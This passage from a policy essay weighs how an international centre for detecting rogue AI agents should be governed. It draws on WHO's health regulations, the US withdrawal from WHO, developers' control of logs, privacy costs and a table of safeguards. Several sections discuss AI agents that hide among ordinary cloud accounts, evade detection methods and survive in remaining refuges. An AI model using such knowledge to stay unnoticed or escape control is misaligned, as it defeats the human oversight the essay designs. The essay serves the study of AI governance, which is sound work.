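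The third premise has more historical support. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to a new international board and stricter standards for banks. They expect an AI crisis to create a similar opening. To prepare for it, they want AI safety institutes to have formal powers to respond to one, not only to monitor and advise. But a failure doesn't always enlarge an international body. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

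WHO's power has grown after two crises, but only its power to warn. The 2005 Regulations, which followed SARS, covered far more diseases than the old ones. Think Global Health's *The Amendments to the International Health Regulations Are Not a Breakthrough* notes that they also let the Director-General declare an emergency over the affected country's objections. After COVID-19, states proposed more than 300 changes and adopted far fewer. They created the higher "pandemic emergency" level but rejected an "early action alert" for less serious events. The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger compliance mechanism but got a committee that can only consult and assist.

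In both cases, member states decided how far WHO's mandate would grow. The opt-out procedure makes growth easier because amendments bind any state that doesn't object in time. States had ten months to object to the 2024 amendments. Eleven rejected them, seven only because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes. Founders of an AI detector could instead require each government to accept any new power explicitly. That would be slower and might leave members with different obligations, but no government would take on a duty because it missed a deadline.

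### The American case against WHO

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health department's announcement, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that they would let WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". In a joint statement that HHS published the same day, Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other grounds:

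- The amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies and gave it undue influence over American health policy.
- Their wording was vague, so international responses might focus on political issues such as solidarity.
- They encouraged controls on health information that could stifle scientific debate.
- They compelled countries to adopt digital health documents.
- They did too little about political influence and censorship at WHO, most notably from China.

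The claim about lockdowns is wrong because the Regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. States can also keep issuing paper vaccination certificates. The United States had proposed 13 amendments in January 2022. Cullinan (2025), in *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'*, adds that under the previous administration the United States was a vice-chair of the group that negotiated the final text.

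The concern about information is better founded. The amended Regulations ask states to develop their ability to deal with misinformation, and a government could use that as an excuse for censorship. Switzerland accepted the amendments but entered a reservation on this point, citing freedom of expression.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons: WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to adopt urgent reforms and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. In a separate HHS statement, Kennedy and Rubio accused WHO of following an agenda driven by hostile nations and of obstructing information that could have saved American lives. Mexico Business News' *World Health Organization Responds to US Withdrawal Notification* reports that WHO replied that the reasons were untrue and that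 it serves all its members impartially.

Kennedy had also complained that WHO failed to enforce the existing rules against China. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University who helped draft the amendments, replied that Kennedy could not condemn both enforcement powers and the lack of enforcement. But the two complaints can be consistent, because a body may be too weak to get information out of a great power and still influence what smaller countries do.

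Others complain that states have too little control over WHO's own staff. The new committee of member states first met on 31 August 2026. That day, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) criticised its draft rules in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, written for Third World Network, a nonprofit that often takes the side of developing countries. The draft did not mention oversight of WHO's own work under the Regulations. It also had the committee's chair and vice-chair choose a subcommittee of experts from WHO's lists, with help from WHO staff. Governments could do little more than propose names for one of the lists.

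Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar fear that WHO's staff and experts could set the committee's agenda. A shared AI detector would face the same problem, since its technical staff would understand its threshold far better than most of the diplomats supervising them. But letting governments choose the experts might increase political influence, which the United States gave as a reason for leaving WHO.

WHO's record partly supports the premises about pressure and growth, but it doesn't support the conclusion that a shared detector ends up in command. The United States gave three official reasons for leaving WHO, and none was that WHO had given it an order. So a detector can lose its most important member even if it never gains the power to give orders.

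### When one member supplies most of the data

According to HHS, the United States had recently been paying WHO about $111 million a year in compulsory dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, so about 84 per cent of the money was voluntary. When it left, the United States ended all funding, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in technical working groups. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that, by WHO's account, the United States owed more than $133 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. A US official denied that the country had to pay before leaving.

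An AI detector would depend on the United States for data as well as money. If American developers and cloud companies supplied most of the reports, Washington could cripple the detector by telling them to stop. Even a hint that it might leave could persuade the centre to ignore American military systems or soften an alert about an American company. China could do the same with evidence about its own developers.

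The members could limit each country's share of the budget, but they can't increase the number of countries that supply the data. Keeping copies of past reports in several countries would at least preserve what the centre already had.

A country that supplies data may also want something in return. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but have not settled how countries should share samples and genetic data from new diseases. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* reports that wealthy countries want a database that scientists everywhere can use freely. Many poorer countries want users to register and sign contracts first, so that the countries supplying the data are sure to get vaccines and drugs. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20 per cent of the vaccines made during a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but have not agreed to make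 this a condition of using the data.

James Love, who directs the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to any product that companies make from it. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that countries would lose their bargaining power, because a company could refuse to sign a contract years later. A similar dispute could arise over AI incidents, because a country that shares records of an attack on its hospitals might reasonably want cheap access to the security tools that companies build from those records.

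The United States has been making separate deals in which countries supply data on diseases in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares the deals to termites in a house that WHO's members are still building. The United States could offer similar deals for data on AI incidents, perhaps in return for access to its companies' advanced models. Each partner might be better off than with no deal, but only the United States would have the complete collection of data.

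### The companies that own the logs

Developers can use all four of the detector's powers before a centre receives anything. They choose which of their agents to monitor closely and what counts as an incident. They also decide whether to blame the model, the user or an attacker, and whom to tell first. OpenAI, for example, asked outside experts to review only seven days of the Hugging Face case.

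A company can mislead the centre without lying. It might report 40 minor incidents promptly and describe a serious one as a bug. The company would then look unusually open in the centre's figures. It could also send the centre many accurate reports about a competitor's model and few about its own.

Laws that require developers to keep logs and report intrusions would reduce this power. So would reports from victims and cloud providers, which the centre could compare with the developer's version. Government examiners could also help by picking a week of logs at random and looking for incidents the developer should have reported. With billions of runs, they would still miss a great deal, but the developer could not know in advance which week they would read.

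Developers have reasonable objections. Logs contain customers' secrets and details of unreleased models, and examiners might later work for a rival.

### The cost to privacy

Kennedy warned that the amended International Health Regulations laid the groundwork for medical surveillance of every human being. The Regulations contain no such scheme, and much of what WHO needs from governments is case counts and laboratory results. A similar fear about an AI detector would be harder to dismiss, because the detector may have to examine ordinary customers' records to find an agent that uses a stolen account and behaves much like a customer.

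Cloud records show who rents a server, when, from where and how they pay. Network traffic can show that someone regularly contacts a lawyer, a clinic or a banned newspaper, even if nobody reads the messages. Chatbot conversations may include medical worries or a company's plans.

Most of the people a detector flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose agents control 10 of a million cloud accounts, and software catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 9 agents and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so more than 99 per cent of the accounts investigators open belong to innocent people.

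Police and spies would also want the records for other purposes. A government could claim to be searching for AI agents, ask for the details of everyone who hides their location online, and use the list to find dissidents. The health regulations forbid using personal data in ways incompatible with its original purpose or keeping it longer than necessary. An AI detector could adopt the same rule, but would have trouble enforcing it against a member that already had a copy of the records.

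### What safeguards prevent and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to raw data | Staff or a favoured member seeing a threat first, or controlling the only analysis | Any member can leak or misuse the data, so companies and agencies share less |
| Several independent fusion centres | One centre's error or bias reaching every government | More money and scarce specialists; conflicting alerts |
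| No official verdict | The centre harming a company or state by wrongly blaming it | Small states must judge for themselves or trust a powerful one |
| Published methods | Hidden changes to what the centre watches or to its threshold | Agents and criminals can learn how to stay unnoticed |
| Recorded dissent | A false appearance of agreement | Some delay; a government that prefers to wait can cite the dissent |
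| Time-limited mandates | Powers that outlast the need for them | A powerful member can demand concessions in return for renewal |
| Local analysis that exports only alerts | A central store of private records | The centre cannot recheck a local result, and may miss links between countries |

Giving every member equal access to raw data conflicts with analysing that data locally. The CTBTO can share its data with every member because seismic readings contain nothing private. An AI centre would have to separate private records from the rest. It could send addresses, server names and suspicious files to all members, and leave conversations and customer details with the organisations that hold them.

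Local analysis would also have made the invented incident harder to solve. Analysts connected countries B and C by finding the same encoded text in both, which they could not have done if each country had reported only that something looked odd. One solution is to export a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, so the centre can find a match without seeing either file. But if an agent changes one character, the hash changes completely and the centre finds no match. Hashes also protect short items poorly. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type, so anyone who has the hash of an address can quickly identify it by calculating the hash of every possible address.

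A second fusion centre, like a second monitor, is useful only if it has different data or methods. Even independent centres would sometimes confuse people, as the two tsunami forecasts for the Solomon Islands did. That confusion seems acceptable, because a government that sees two estimates at least knows that experts disagree.

Even if a centre refuses to issue verdicts, it can expose a company to suspicion, because journalists can work out who owns a server once the centre has named it as the source of an attack. Publishing the analysts' dissent might protect a wrongly suspected company better than withholding a verdict, because the public would learn immediately that some analysts suspected a human attacker.

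Publishing the detection methods would help agents evade them, so the centre could publish its general rules and show the details only to inspectors from several member states. Individual alerts, as well as the centre's mandate, could have time limits. Like WHO's temporary recommendations, an alert about a company's model would then lapse unless someone renewed it.

These safeguards limit the centre's power. They would not stop a dominant member from leaving or make a company hand over its logs, and for an AI detector, the power of those who supply the data may be the larger problem.

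### A stronger body or none at all

Some people would welcome expanding a detector's mandate. They think a body that could warn but not act would let governments repeat February 2020, when they had been warned and wasted the month. A single command could also deal better with agents that can recover as long as one refuge remains. Wilkinson and colleagues want investment in tools that could shut down a model during a crisis, and somebody would need the authority to use them.

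This view is more convincing the greater the danger from AI. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. If he is right, an overbearing agency could be a much smaller risk than AI itself. Representative Ansari responded to his essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she was asking Congress to act, so even very strict control of AI doesn't have to begin with an international body.

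A strong body would be hard to correct. If it wrongly shut down a model, or a faction took it over, there might be no other institution powerful enough to intervene. Governments that created one during a crisis would probably give it powers before agreeing on how to limit them.

The Trump administration takes the opposite position. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". But his government has agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, so it evidently accepts some sharing of warnings.

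There is a serious case for dealing with other countries one at a time, because the United States can choose partners it trusts, protect its sources and end an agreement that isn't working. This approach also creates no permanent staff with an interest in expanding its own role. A shared detector with no power over developers would not be regulation in the usual sense, but it could come close if national laws required a company to suspend its model whenever the centre issued an alert.

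Under separate agreements, nobody would combine the evidence that different partners hold, except perhaps the United States, which would be a party to most of the agreements. Small countries would also have less say than they would in a shared centre. A country that needed American warnings would have to accept Washington's terms, and would have no vote on what the United States watched or whom it told first.
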